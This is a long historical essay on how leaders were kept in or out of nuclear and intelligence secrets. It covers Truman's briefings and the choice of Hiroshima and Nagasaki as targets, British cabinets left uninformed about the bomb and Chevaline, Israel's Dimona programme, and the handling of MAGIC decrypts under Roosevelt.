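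The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. More than ten years later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." In the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much unfamiliar information in that time. Groves named Japan as the target but did not name a city. His paper covered isotopes at length but not how many people a bomb might kill. Truman now had full access to the secret, but he depended on Stimson and Groves to tell him which parts mattered.

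### Kyoto, Hiroshima and a "purely military" target

The committee that chose targets first met two days later. Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the members wanted "large urban areas" at least three miles across. At Los Alamos in May, they ranked Kyoto first and Hiroshima second. Kyoto had more than a million people and several war factories, and the scientists present thought its educated residents would be better able to appreciate what the weapon meant. The committee agreed that any strictly military target should be inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed.

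Stimson also chaired the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy. On 31 May its members agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses", according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005). In early June Stimson told Truman that the committee recommended attacking as soon as possible and without warning.

Stimson refused to let the army bomb Kyoto, Japan's former capital and a centre of its culture. Groves regarded this as interference and kept trying to put the city back on the target list. Stimson took the matter to Truman, for the last time on 24 July at the Potsdam Conference. Stimson argued that destroying Kyoto would embitter the Japanese and might push them towards the Soviet Union after the war. According to Stimson's diary, Truman agreed with the utmost emphasis.

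Truman described their agreement differently in his journal the next day. He wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb against military objectives and servicemen, "not women and children", and he described the target as "a purely military one".

Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman meant this literally. Stimson had been contrasting two cities, one of which had more military importance, but on this reading Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. Hiroshima did contain an army base, but soldiers made up fewer than a tenth of the casualties.

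In *A "purely military" target?* (2018), Wellerstein found further evidence in five drafts of the radio address that Truman gave on 9 August. Truman wrote the first draft himself on the voyage home from Potsdam, and it barely mentioned the bomb. The second draft, written after the attack of 6 August, described Hiroshima as "purely a military base", chosen to spare women and children. "Purely" remained through the fifth draft. On the morning of 8 August Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the destroyed city, and newspapers began to print enormous estimates of the dead. In the address he delivered, Truman called Hiroshima "a military base", without "purely", and said that the Americans had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible".

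Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility* mentions another clue from the book. Officials had shown Truman a sample announcement of an atomic attack that gave the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base", at a time when Nagasaki was not on the target list. A president who knew little about Japan would not have learned from it that Nagasaki was a city.

### The second bomb and the halt order

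Wellerstein also argues that Truman did not expect another atomic attack within days of the first. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram with a schedule in which the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. "Tested type" meant only the plutonium design, which the army had tested in New Mexico on 16 July. The uranium bomb meant for Hiroshima was a different type and would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Anyone who missed the distinction would have expected one bomb in early August and another more than two weeks later.

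The air force's orders allowed a much shorter gap. The directive of 25 July told it to bomb Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, and to drop additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The air force needed no further word from the president. Groves drafted the directive, and Stimson and Marshall approved it. The Department of Energy says Truman approved it too, but Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman even read it. On 9 August a crew that could not attack Kokura dropped the second bomb on Nagasaki, killing at least 39,000 people immediately.

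On 10 August Groves informed Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium core was ahead of schedule and that the army could use it on Japan within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that nobody was to release it "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told the cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids".

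Wellerstein regards this order as Truman's first properly informed major decision about the bomb. It also withdrew the standing permission under which officers had bombed Nagasaki. Japan had just offered to surrender, however, and the Department of Energy treats the order as a pause for negotiations. Truman had not ruled out another attack. Hours before he received Japan's final answer on 14 August, the British embassy in Washington reported that he was considering a third bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). Truman had taken back control over the weapon's use, and he later defended it in the post-war dispute over custody of the bombs and under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

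### Did Truman decide?

Truman always presented the bombing as his own considered decision. In December 1945 he drafted a speech for a journalists' dinner, writing that he and Stimson had "weighed that decision most prayerfully". The Department of Energy and the Atomic Heritage Foundation describe a president who heard the Interim Committee's advice and accepted it. According to the foundation, he also planned Japan's last chance to surrender around the bomb schedule. The historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin are much more critical of Truman's choice, but they also think he made a real one between forms of diplomacy and warfare.

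Historians doubted this account long before Wellerstein's book. Barton Bernstein found that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris described Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans, and Groves called Truman's part "noninterference". Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman misunderstood those plans.

Some evidence suggests that Truman knew the bomb would be used on cities. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities" through its bombing of Japan. Stimson added that the air force might leave too little standing for the new weapon to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. His reply makes little sense unless he thought of the bomb as a weapon for use on cities. After Hiroshima, the White House issued a statement, which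 Truman had approved in advance, threatening Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". Groves had also told Truman in April to expect a series of bombs, so only the timing of the second one can have surprised him.

Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, have suggested another explanation for the journal, that Truman either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the targets. He might have written the same words whether he had misunderstood Stimson or wanted to believe that he was sparing women and children. The speech drafts are similarly ambiguous, since an official who wanted to reassure the public could also have written them.

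Wellerstein accepts that his reading is an interpretation. He wrote in 2018 that the drafts were "not at all" conclusive, and in *What You May Not Know About Truman* he rates his claims as "more likely than not". Reviewers have mostly found his claims persuasive. In *The Burden of the Bomb*, the former intelligence official John Lauder says Truman decided without actually choosing, and he thinks the case about Hiroshima is strong. Publishers Weekly called Wellerstein's book "a remarkable act of reading between the lines".

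The claim about the second bomb seems better supported, because the ambiguous telegram survives and nobody has produced a record of a warning to Truman about Nagasaki. The claim about Hiroshima depends more on guessing what he was thinking. Even if he deceived himself, his advisers do not seem to have corrected him. Publishers Weekly, summarising the book, reports that Stimson's notes of his meetings with Truman never mention telling him that the bomb would kill civilians.

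It is less clear that anyone meant to keep this from Truman. In 2014 Wellerstein doubted that Stimson had tried to mislead him, and attributed the misunderstanding mainly to Truman's lack of curiosity about nuclear matters. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues in the book that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Hiroshima and Kyoto to save Kyoto. Stimson could have done this without hiding any documents. Truman was entitled to ask how many people lived in Hiroshima, but apparently he did not.

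### The scientists' petition

Some of the project's scientists tried to give Truman other advice. In June a committee at its Chicago laboratory, under the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island instead of attacking Japan without warning. Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, sent the Franck report to Stimson's office with a note expressing his doubts. Compton and three other senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then recommended early military use. According to Wellerstein, no one ever asked Truman to choose between a demonstration and an attack.

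Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, tried to reach the president directly. His petition of 17 July carried about 68 signatures. The signers warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb, though they did not reject every military use of it. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Groves, who had him under surveillance, passed it to Stimson's office only on 1 August, a week after the strike order and while Truman was still in Europe. Truman never saw it. The public learned of this only in 1963, when *Look* magazine obtained top-secret papers, as *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* reported at the time.

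The petition might well have changed nothing, since Stimson already knew the main arguments and had not adopted them. Every president also relies on advisers to screen incoming messages. But secrecy kept the scientists from writing to a newspaper or talking to a senator, so they had to send their objections through the general whose project they were criticising.

### What Stalin already knew

The secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. Soviet agents in London had reported on British bomb research by the autumn of 1941. In September 1942 Stalin ordered Soviet work on uranium, nine months before Stimson asked Senator Truman to stop looking into Pasco. By June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb.

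At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without an interpreter and mentioned, as casually as he could, a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Groves had warned Truman in April about Soviet spying, but Truman did not realise that Stalin was already well informed about the bomb. Stalin may not have known exactly when or where the Americans planned to use it, but he had known about the project for at least two and a half years before Truman's first full briefing.

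## British and Israeli prime ministers who kept the bomb from their cabinets

Winston Churchill kept most of the atomic secret from his deputy prime minister, Clement Attlee, while Roosevelt was leaving Truman out of it. Attlee succeeded Churchill as prime minister on 26 July 1945, eleven days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and soon began keeping the bomb secret from most of his own cabinet.

Keeping the bomb from the cabinet was more serious in Britain than it would have been in the United States. An American president can overrule the cabinet, but under the British constitution ministers govern jointly and must defend the government's decisions or resign. A British prime minister can also give a subject to a committee of hand-picked ministers, whose decisions bind the rest. Ministers could therefore become answerable for a weapon they had never discussed. In Israel, David Ben-Gurion began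 a nuclear programme in a similar way in the 1950s, and Israeli governments have never officially acknowledged the weapons it produced.

### Churchill's private project

Two émigré scientists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in March 1940 that an atomic bomb would need far less uranium than anyone had thought. According to the British Academy's *Chronology* of British nuclear decisions, a government committee judged such a bomb feasible in July 1941. Churchill approved a secret project the next month under the cover name "Tube Alloys". In 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, advised him to move the design work to the United States because of its scale and cost.

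In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that their countries would never use the atomic bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties unless both agreed. This gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, but hardly anyone in the British government knew about it.

On 21 March 1944 Anderson proposed a full briefing for the War Cabinet, the Chiefs of Staff and the three ministers responsible for the armed services. He also wanted the foreign secretary to organise a study of international control, because he expected a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union without such control. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, supported him. Churchill replied "I do not agree" and wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?", although Anderson had just listed what ministers could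 do. Churchill rejected a second request in April. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes these refusals as part of his tight personal control of atomic policy.

Anderson and his allies then tried to reach Churchill through the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who shared their views. Cherwell took Bohr to see the prime minister on 16 May. Churchill kept interrupting to talk to Cherwell about other things, and told Bohr he would be honoured to receive a letter from him, "but not about politics". British diplomats next coached Bohr for a meeting with Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic. But in September Churchill and Roosevelt rejected international control in their Hyde Park memorandum and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking to the Russians.

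Anderson's group defended Bohr against that suspicion but stopped helping with the campaign. In July 1945, when Bohr wanted to fly back to Washington, Anderson arranged travel difficulties to keep him in London until the Americans had used the bomb. Anderson still favoured international control, but he had lost the argument about who should know and was now enforcing the secrecy he had tried to end.

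Fear of leaks does not fully explain who was told about the bomb. On 8 February 1945 Sir Edward Appleton, who ran the government's scientific research department, called on King George VI's private secretary, Sir Alan Lascelles, to discuss secret sites that the king wanted to visit. Appleton told him that a couple of atomic bombs would end the war with Japan overnight. Lascelles recorded this in his diary, which was not published until 2005. In the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy judges that after this conversation Lascelles knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson.

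The military also knew little. The Chiefs of Staff received a briefing on German atomic research in November 1944 but remained largely unaware of Britain's own project. Admiral Lord Mountbatten, who commanded Allied forces in South-East Asia, complained to Truman at Potsdam that he had not been kept informed.

### How Britain consented to Hiroshima

At the end of April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the joint committee that oversaw the project, warned London that the Americans would soon need a British view on using the bomb. They planned to test one in July and drop one on Japan in August. Churchill and Anderson discussed what form Britain's consent should take, but not whether to give it.

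On 29 June Anderson asked Churchill for authority to agree to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, and Churchill initialled the request. Cherwell and Hymans date the initials to 1 July, while Kevin Ruane's *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war* dates them to 2 July. On 4 July Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee at the Pentagon that "the British Government concurred". The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* cover the matter in two sentences. Britain held a general election the next day. According to Hymans, the consent covered any atomic attack the Americans might make on Japan, including the one on Nagasaki.

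"The British Government" here meant Churchill and a few advisers. By January 1953 Churchill had forgotten the details and asked Cherwell for a summary. Cherwell replied that, so far as he could tell, neither the cabinet nor its Defence Committee had ever discussed the question. He was fairly certain that Anderson, with his support, had tried again to bring it to the cabinet in the spring of 1945, but he could find no papers about the attempt. The historian M. R. D. Foot gives a different account, in which the cabinet heard of the bomb once and agreed off the cuff to its use. Cherwell is the better witness because he had taken part and was writing privately to Churchill, who would have welcomed a record of cabinet approval.

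Historians disagree about whether a cabinet debate could have changed anything. Ruane regards the American request as mainly a diplomatic courtesy, since Washington had already settled its plans. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing thought Britain was too weak to do more than approve. Hymans replies that Britain had more influence in 1944, when American thinking was still unsettled, and that only Churchill stopped it from arguing for international control. Churchill wrote in his memoirs that there was never a moment's discussion about whether to use the bomb. Hymans calls this disingenuous, because Churchill had made sure there was none. Anderson, Cherwell and the ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, all had reservations, and Halifax, on his own initiative, raised with Stimson the idea of giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

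Attlee had been Churchill's deputy prime minister during the war. Hymans quotes him as having known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon when he took office, but in the fuller quotation in Hennessy's essay, Attlee told his former press secretary that he had known absolutely nothing about the consequences of dropping the bomb, except that it was larger and more powerful than an ordinary one. In his memoirs he wrote that he had not known in June 1945 that the project was about to succeed. Both statements are consistent with his having known that a project existed.

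### The argument of April 1954

Churchill, prime minister again from 1951, had to explain the wartime secrecy to the House of Commons on 13 April 1954. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, the Labour member George Thomas asked whether the Quebec Agreement had been too secret even for the War Cabinet. Churchill answered that Anderson and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, had known of it, but that he could not say how much others had understood. Foot writes that even Eden was left in ignorance, and Churchill had a motive for overstating how many people knew.

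Churchill had sent a telegram from Quebec to the deputy prime minister and the War Cabinet, but he thought the words "Tube Alloys" might have "slipped out at some point". Herbert Morrison, who had sat in that War Cabinet, retorted that the Cabinet Office had confirmed to him that the War Cabinet was not informed of the agreement.

Attlee then suggested a middle version, in which the War Cabinet had heard that there had been talks and some agreement with the Americans, but not what the agreement contained. Churchill said he did not think he disagreed. This is probably the best account available, because Attlee gave up part of his claim to ignorance and Churchill gave up his claim to have consulted his colleagues. If this version is right, the agreement was a shallow secret, since ministers knew it existed and could have asked about it. But if the telegram no longer mentioned Tube Alloys, they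 may not have realised that the agreement concerned a bomb.

Churchill also remarked that cabinet records were not conclusive, because in such conversations one often said, "Do not put that down". Morrison asked whether he was claiming that there had been an unrecorded discussion. Churchill instead cited the records, in which an official had deleted the words "Tube Alloys" in red ink.

Attlee suggested it would have been better to leave the matter alone. His own government had replaced the Quebec Agreement in January 1948 with another agreement, still unpublished, and he and Morrison had managed the British bomb through two committees that most of their colleagues knew little or nothing about.

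### GEN 75 and the uranium plant

Attlee created the larger of these committees on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki. Officials called it GEN 75, after its number in the Cabinet Office's series of temporary committees. It came to include Morrison, the foreign secretary Ernest Bevin, the chancellor of the exchequer Hugh Dalton, Stafford Cripps of the Board of Trade, Arthur Greenwood and the minister of supply, John Wilmot. The committee did not report to the full cabinet, and ministers outside it may not have known it existed.

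The cabinet did discuss atomic diplomacy, although the committee decided what Britain would build. Before Attlee went to Washington in November 1945, the cabinet debated whether to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union. Bevin argued that Britain had "everything to gain and little to lose" by doing so, according to Oxford University Press (2015). The cabinet eventually backed Attlee, who did not want to give the Soviets practical knowledge of how to make the weapon.

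On 18 December GEN 75 authorised a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to produce plutonium. Three weeks earlier an MP had asked Attlee about future spending on the bomb. Hansard (1945) records that he gave figures for the research station at Harwell, about £1 million to build and £500,000 a year to run. He said "other important developments" would probably cost a substantial amount, but that he could give no estimate.

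In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain. The British Chiefs of Staff had already recommended that Britain build its own bombs and thought it would need 200 by 1957. The physicist Patrick Blackett opposed the idea in a paper he sent to GEN 75, and the Foreign Office called his paper "dangerous and misleading rubbish".

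GEN 75 met on 25 October to consider a plant for making uranium-235, the explosive used at Hiroshima, at a cost of £30–40 million over five years. Dalton and Cripps argued that an economy still recovering from the war could not afford it. Sir Michael Perrin, an official at the meeting, recalled that the committee was about to reject the plant when Bevin arrived late. Bevin said he did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to the way the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, had just talked to him. He said Britain had to have the thing, whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The committee approved the plant.

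Perrin told this story in a BBC documentary in 1982, almost 36 years later, and Bevin's famous phrase does not appear in the minutes. Hennessy attributes the omission to the austere style of Cabinet Office minutes, and Bevin may well have said it. But the ministers at the meeting decided only on the uranium plant, and no group of ministers had yet formally decided that Britain would make a bomb.

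### The single meeting of GEN 163

Attlee took that decision to a new and smaller committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on 8 January 1947. Morrison, Bevin and Wilmot, who had also been on GEN 75, were joined by A. V. Alexander, the minister of defence, and Lord Addison, who dealt with the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth. Dalton, Cripps and Greenwood did not attend.

Lord Portal, the wartime head of the air force who now ran atomic production, had prepared the proposal. The British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* includes a note by Portal dated 31 December and a letter that the cabinet secretary, Sir Edward Bridges, wrote to Attlee the day before the meeting. Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The six ministers authorised research and development on atomic weapons under special secrecy and agreed that the physicist William Penney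 should lead the work. Penney did not hear of this until May.

*What's the Context?* (2022), written by the government's own historians for the History of Government blog, says the spending ministers' absence was "no coincidence". It also calls the decision essential, because a bomb would take about five years to build and Britain had no guarantee of American protection. That urgency explains why Attlee wanted a decision in January, but not why he wanted it made without his chancellor.

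Fear of leaks does not explain the exclusion of Dalton and Cripps any better. Both had sat on GEN 75 and already knew about the plutonium reactor and the uranium plant. They stood out because they had objected to the cost ten weeks earlier. The evidence therefore indicates that Attlee left them out mainly because he expected them to object again, though Greenwood's absence suggests that he also wanted a smaller group. The two men had opposed an expensive plant, not the bomb, and had lost that argument. Had they been invited, they might have lost again, but Dalton, as chancellor, could at least have asked what the weapon would cost.

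A standing committee on atomic energy, which included both men, took over in February 1947. It met only fourteen times in the next five years, and small temporary committees continued to make the important decisions. Officials prepared a brief on atomic weapons research for Attlee to use at a GEN 75 meeting in March 1948, so the larger group probably considered the subject eventually.

### What Parliament knew and suspected

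On 12 May 1948, sixteen months after GEN 163 met, Parliament officially learned that Britain was developing atomic weapons. George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether work on modern weapons was making adequate progress. According to Hansard (1948), Alexander replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When Jeger asked for more information, Alexander refused, saying it would not be in the public interest.

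That one sentence turned the formally undisclosed programme into a shallow secret. Members could now ask about it, but ministers told them nothing more. When the Labour pacifist Emrys Hughes asked about spending on the bomb in July 1949, Alexander offered to send him a copy of the 1948 answer (Hansard 1949). In December Hughes asked whether Britain could now make a bomb, and the minister of supply, George Strauss, would not say. In the same exchange, another Labour member, Sydney Silverman, pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both let it be known that they could, and asked why the British public should not know the same about Britain (Hansard 1949).

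Members of Parliament had shown plenty of interest before 1948. Matti Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, found that Parliament referred to atomic energy on 150 occasions in 1945 and 1946, and used this to challenge Gowing's view that it had neither a say nor an interest in the subject. Two weeks after Nagasaki, Sir Waldron Smithers asked Attlee to promise that no foreign power would get the secrets of the bomb without the Commons' consent. Attlee replied, according to Hansard's *atomic bomb secrets* (1945), that the government would take full account of members' views but could make no such promise.

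One member, Captain Raymond Blackburn, even worked out the outline of the Quebec Agreement, and in October 1945 he told the House that Churchill and Roosevelt must have made a secret agreement. In a debate the following month, Churchill said that this pointed to a breach of confidence. Blackburn replied that he had inferred it from published papers, including the official American report on the bomb. In the same November speech, according to Hansard, Churchill said he took it to be "already agreed" that Britain should make atomic bombs and store them at home, and nobody contradicted him. The government historians conclude that GEN 163 only formalized what many people had assumed since Hiroshima.

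This evidence weakens the claim that Attlee hid the bomb completely. Roitto also argues that parliamentary questions limited the government in its dealings with Washington. But that study ends in August 1946, before the uranium plant and the decision of January 1947. A member of Parliament who assumed that Britain would someday have a bomb could not object to its price or vote on whether it should come before houses and coal. Churchill could hardly have known in 1945 that the bomb was "already agreed", because ministers did not agree to it for another fourteen months.

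### The hidden £100 million

Churchill discovered how far work on the bomb had gone when he returned to office. Officials briefed him on the project in November 1951, and in December they briefed him on how its cost was hidden. Two days later he authorised a test, which took place off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952.

Later that month Churchill told the Commons that, as "an old Parliamentarian", he was "rather astonished" that governments had spent well over £100 million without making Parliament aware of it. He then announced that he would follow the same precedents in presenting the accounts (Hansard, 1952). Five days later Hughes asked what he would do to give Parliament more control, and Churchill said he was content with the example Labour had set.

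Another Conservative, Sir Herbert Williams, disputed that the money was hidden. According to Hansard (1952), he pointed out that the Ministry of Supply's estimates for the current year contained exactly £100 million, which any member could easily have found. But Churchill was talking about money that Labour had already spent, and a figure in the 1952 estimates could not have helped members voting in 1948. A reader also learns little from a large sum in a ministry's accounts unless the entry shows what the money will buy. The Labour member Norman Smith gave a more direct defence, saying that both the spending and the way it was presented had been in the public interest.

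The secrecy continued after Churchill left office, and both parties found it convenient in government despite having objected to it in opposition. In June 1956 Hughes asked the minister, Reginald Maudling, what Britain had spent on nuclear weapons between 1951 and 1955, and reminded him of Churchill's attack on Labour. Maudling replied that it would not be in the public interest to say (Hansard, 1956).

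### The hydrogen bomb reaches the cabinet

Churchill did consult his cabinet about building a hydrogen bomb. On 13 April 1954, he told a small group of ministers that he would like the full cabinet to authorise it. But on 16 June his Defence Policy Committee approved a programme to build the bomb, three weeks before the cabinet discussed it.

The cabinet meeting of 7 July broke up in disarray. Some ministers complained that nobody had consulted them, though they were also quarrelling about Churchill's plan for talks with the Soviet leaders. They returned to the bomb the next day and discussed its cost and morality. Michael Quinlan notes in *Introduction* that this was rare in British nuclear discussions. On 26 July the cabinet agreed to make the weapon, and the government announced the decision in a defence paper in February 1955.

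The protest did not change the outcome, but it gained ministers nearly three weeks and a real discussion, which Dalton and Cripps never had in January 1947. Officials still removed the planned number of bombs before giving the full cabinet a briefing that the Chiefs of Staff had prepared for the Defence Policy Committee.

### Chevaline

The project concealed longest from Parliament was an effort to get British nuclear missiles past Moscow's defences. In the late 1960s Britain put its nuclear weapons on submarines that carried American Polaris missiles, while the Soviet Union was building a ring of defensive missiles around Moscow. British scientists studied warheads that could survive a nearby nuclear explosion and devices to confuse the defences. The project was first called Super Antelope and later Chevaline.

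Only a few ministers at a time controlled the project. On 30 October 1973 the Conservative prime minister, Edward Heath, approved its development with his foreign secretary, defence secretary and chancellor. Labour returned to power in March 1974 under Harold Wilson, who consulted James Callaghan and Denis Healey before letting a related nuclear test go ahead in Nevada in May. Wilson wrote a paper explaining the test to the cabinet at the end of July, but other business delayed it and ministers did not see it until September.

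In October 1974 Labour won another election with a manifesto that renounced "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". On 20 November Wilson told the full cabinet that keeping the existing force credible would require improvements. He said these were "relatively cheap" and would not amount to a new generation of missiles. A few ministers dissented, but the cabinet agreed. It therefore knew that an upgrade was under way, so Chevaline was not entirely secret from it.

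The cabinet did not know what the upgrade would cost. In July 1974 officials had estimated about £170 million over ten years. By 1977 the estimate had risen to £810 million. Inflation accounts for much of the increase, but at 1972 prices the new estimate was still £494 million, nearly three times the figure ministers had used in 1974. Callaghan, now prime minister, and a small group decided to carry on, a few months after the government had made deep spending cuts to obtain a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

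Callaghan used a similar group to consider what should replace Polaris. In December 1978 he met Healey, Foreign Secretary David Owen and Defence Secretary Fred Mulley without the full cabinet's knowledge. In January 1979 President Jimmy Carter privately agreed to supply Trident missiles if a British cabinet asked for them. Labour's manifesto that spring promised "a full and informed debate" before any decision.

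Francis Pym, the defence secretary in Margaret Thatcher's new Conservative government, revealed Chevaline to Parliament on 24 January 1980. By then it had cost £1 billion, or £530 million at 1972 prices. Nearly all of the growth in its real cost had therefore happened before 1977, when members of Parliament did not know the project existed.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, reported on Chevaline in 1982, when the money had already been spent and the new warheads were months from going to sea. It criticised the Ministry of Defence for running such a large project for so long without telling Parliament about it or its rising cost, and called for regular reports on major projects. This led to the ministry's later annual statements to the committee on its biggest equipment programmes.

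Quinlan, who later became the ministry's most senior official, gives two reasons for the secrecy. Labour's leaders wanted to avoid exposing the programme to powerful cabinet colleagues who opposed nuclear weapons. The ministry also feared that the project would fail, and that admitting failure would show Moscow that British missiles could not get through. Quinlan considers the fear of failure the more legitimate reason. Both reasons fit the timing, since by 1980 the engineers were confident and the cabinet had no bloc of anti-nuclear ministers. His remark about Labour is especially credible because he supported the deterrent and gained nothing by admitting that its managers had been hiding the programme from ministers as well as from the Soviet Union.

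### Ben-Gurion and Dimona

Ben-Gurion had even fewer colleagues to persuade, because he was both prime minister and defence minister. Shimon Peres, the young director general of the defence ministry, negotiated with France, and in October 1957 the two countries signed agreements for a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert. French firms also helped to build an underground plant there to extract the reactor's plutonium, which could be used in bombs.

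The historian Avner Cohen, in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), found that Ben-Gurion did not ask the full cabinet or the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to decide on the project. A few senior ministers knew about it, including the finance minister, Levi Eshkol, and the foreign minister, Golda Meir. The Knesset's committee on foreign affairs and defence, which hears military secrets in private, seems to have received no proper account of it before 1960. By 1958, all the members of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission except the chairman, Ernst David Bergmann, had resigned.

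Peres later wrote that private appeals to wealthy supporters of Israel abroad raised more than $40 million, about half the cost of the reactor. Attlee's officials had to hide spending on the bomb among sums that Parliament approved, but donations needed no vote, so the Knesset could not have found the project in the budget.

Israel's best-known cover story was meant for the Americans. In September 1960 the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, noticed the building site from a helicopter, and an Israeli official told him it was a textile plant. Israeli officials later described it as a metals research centre. By December American intelligence had concluded that it was a reactor, and the news reached the British and American press.

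On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset that Israel was building a 24-megawatt research reactor for industry, agriculture, medicine and science. He said it was for peaceful purposes and did not mention the plutonium plant. As in Germany in 1926, parliament learned of the secret from foreign newspapers, and the government omitted the most important part when explaining it.

Israel deceived Washington because American pressure might have stopped the project. President John F. Kennedy pressed Ben-Gurion hard for inspections, and American scientists visited Dimona several times between 1961 and 1969, but their hosts hid the underground plant from them. Ben-Gurion could argue that every minister who knew the truth made a leak to the Americans more likely. But some Israeli politicians also doubted that the country should rely on nuclear weapons. Yigal Allon and Israel Galili, who wanted to spend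 the money on conventional forces, made their case to Ben-Gurion at a small private meeting in 1962, and Israeli voters did not hear it.

The foreign reason for secrecy largely disappeared in September 1969, when Meir, by then prime minister, reached an unwritten understanding with President Richard Nixon. The United States stopped its visits to Dimona and no longer pressed Israel to give up the programme, and Israel agreed not to test a weapon or declare that it had one. The Knesset could not openly discuss all that the American government now knew about the site.

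Israeli governments continued their policy of silence at home. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the underground plant to the London *Sunday Times* in 1986 and spent eighteen years in prison. The Knesset held its first open debate on nuclear weapons in February 2000, more than forty years after the agreements with France, and it lasted less than an hour. Israeli journalists who write about the arsenal have long had to attribute claims that it exists to "foreign reports".

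## American codebreaking withheld from Roosevelt and Truman, 1941–1953

Codebreaking, unlike an atomic bomb, can stop working once an enemy learns about it. A government that discovers a rival is reading its messages can change its codes, and the rival may need years to break the new ones. Everyone who reads a decrypted message is therefore a risk, because they may betray the secret, gossip about it or leave a paper on a desk. Presidents are a risk too, since they have aides, visitors and political reasons to talk.

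Codebreakers can reduce the risk of revealing that they have broken a code by paraphrasing a message and attributing it to "a reliable source". But a president told that an official is a spy has less reason to believe it if he does not know that the information came from the spy's own employers. American officers faced this choice between secrecy and credibility twice in the 1940s, over Japanese telegrams under Franklin Roosevelt and Soviet ones under Harry Truman.

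### MAGIC and the White House in 1941

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading messages between Tokyo and its embassies. Officials called the decoded messages MAGIC. Army analysts had solved the Japanese diplomats' cipher machines, and the Navy helped intercept and translate the traffic. *Diplomatic Messages*, part of an official history of Navy codebreaking, lists the few readers in Washington, who included the secretaries of war, state and the navy, some senior officers and the president's naval aide. The two services had agreed in January that the Army would deliver MAGIC in odd-numbered months and the Navy in even-numbered ones.

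After May the Army sent nothing to the White House. Commander Alwin Kramer, who handled the Navy's deliveries, gave the reasons in a handwritten note of 12 November, *Dissemination to White House* (Kramer, 1941). He wrote that a memorandum for the State Department had gone missing in March, and that in April the Germans had warned the Japanese of a leak and the Americans had tightened security. Army intelligence also distrusted General Edwin Watson, Roosevelt's military aide, because an Army colonel had found a MAGIC memorandum in Watson's wastebasket. Army officers also thought the State Department should take the messages to the president, since nearly all of them concerned diplomacy.

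Kramer wrote before Pearl Harbor, so he had no disaster to excuse, but he was a naval officer describing the Army's motives. He was answering questions from General Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence, who apparently did not know the whole story. Fear of leaks does not fully explain whom the Army excluded, because the missing memorandum was for the State Department, yet Secretary of State Cordell Hull was still receiving MAGIC in November.

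Roosevelt got around the Army through his naval aide, Captain John Beardall. In July Kramer showed Beardall original translations, partly because the president sometimes asked about points in them. Late in September Beardall said Roosevelt wanted to see the material himself, and Kramer asked the Army's permission. On 7 November Beardall asked for more, and Kramer reminded him that November was the Army's month. Beardall had already told Roosevelt this and been ordered to bring the material anyway. Roosevelt said he was seeing it or hearing about it through Hull, but Beardall thought the president grasped things faster by reading. Miles, Watson and Beardall then agreed that Beardall alone would deliver MAGIC to the White House. Daily deliveries began on 12 November, 25 days before the Japanese attack.

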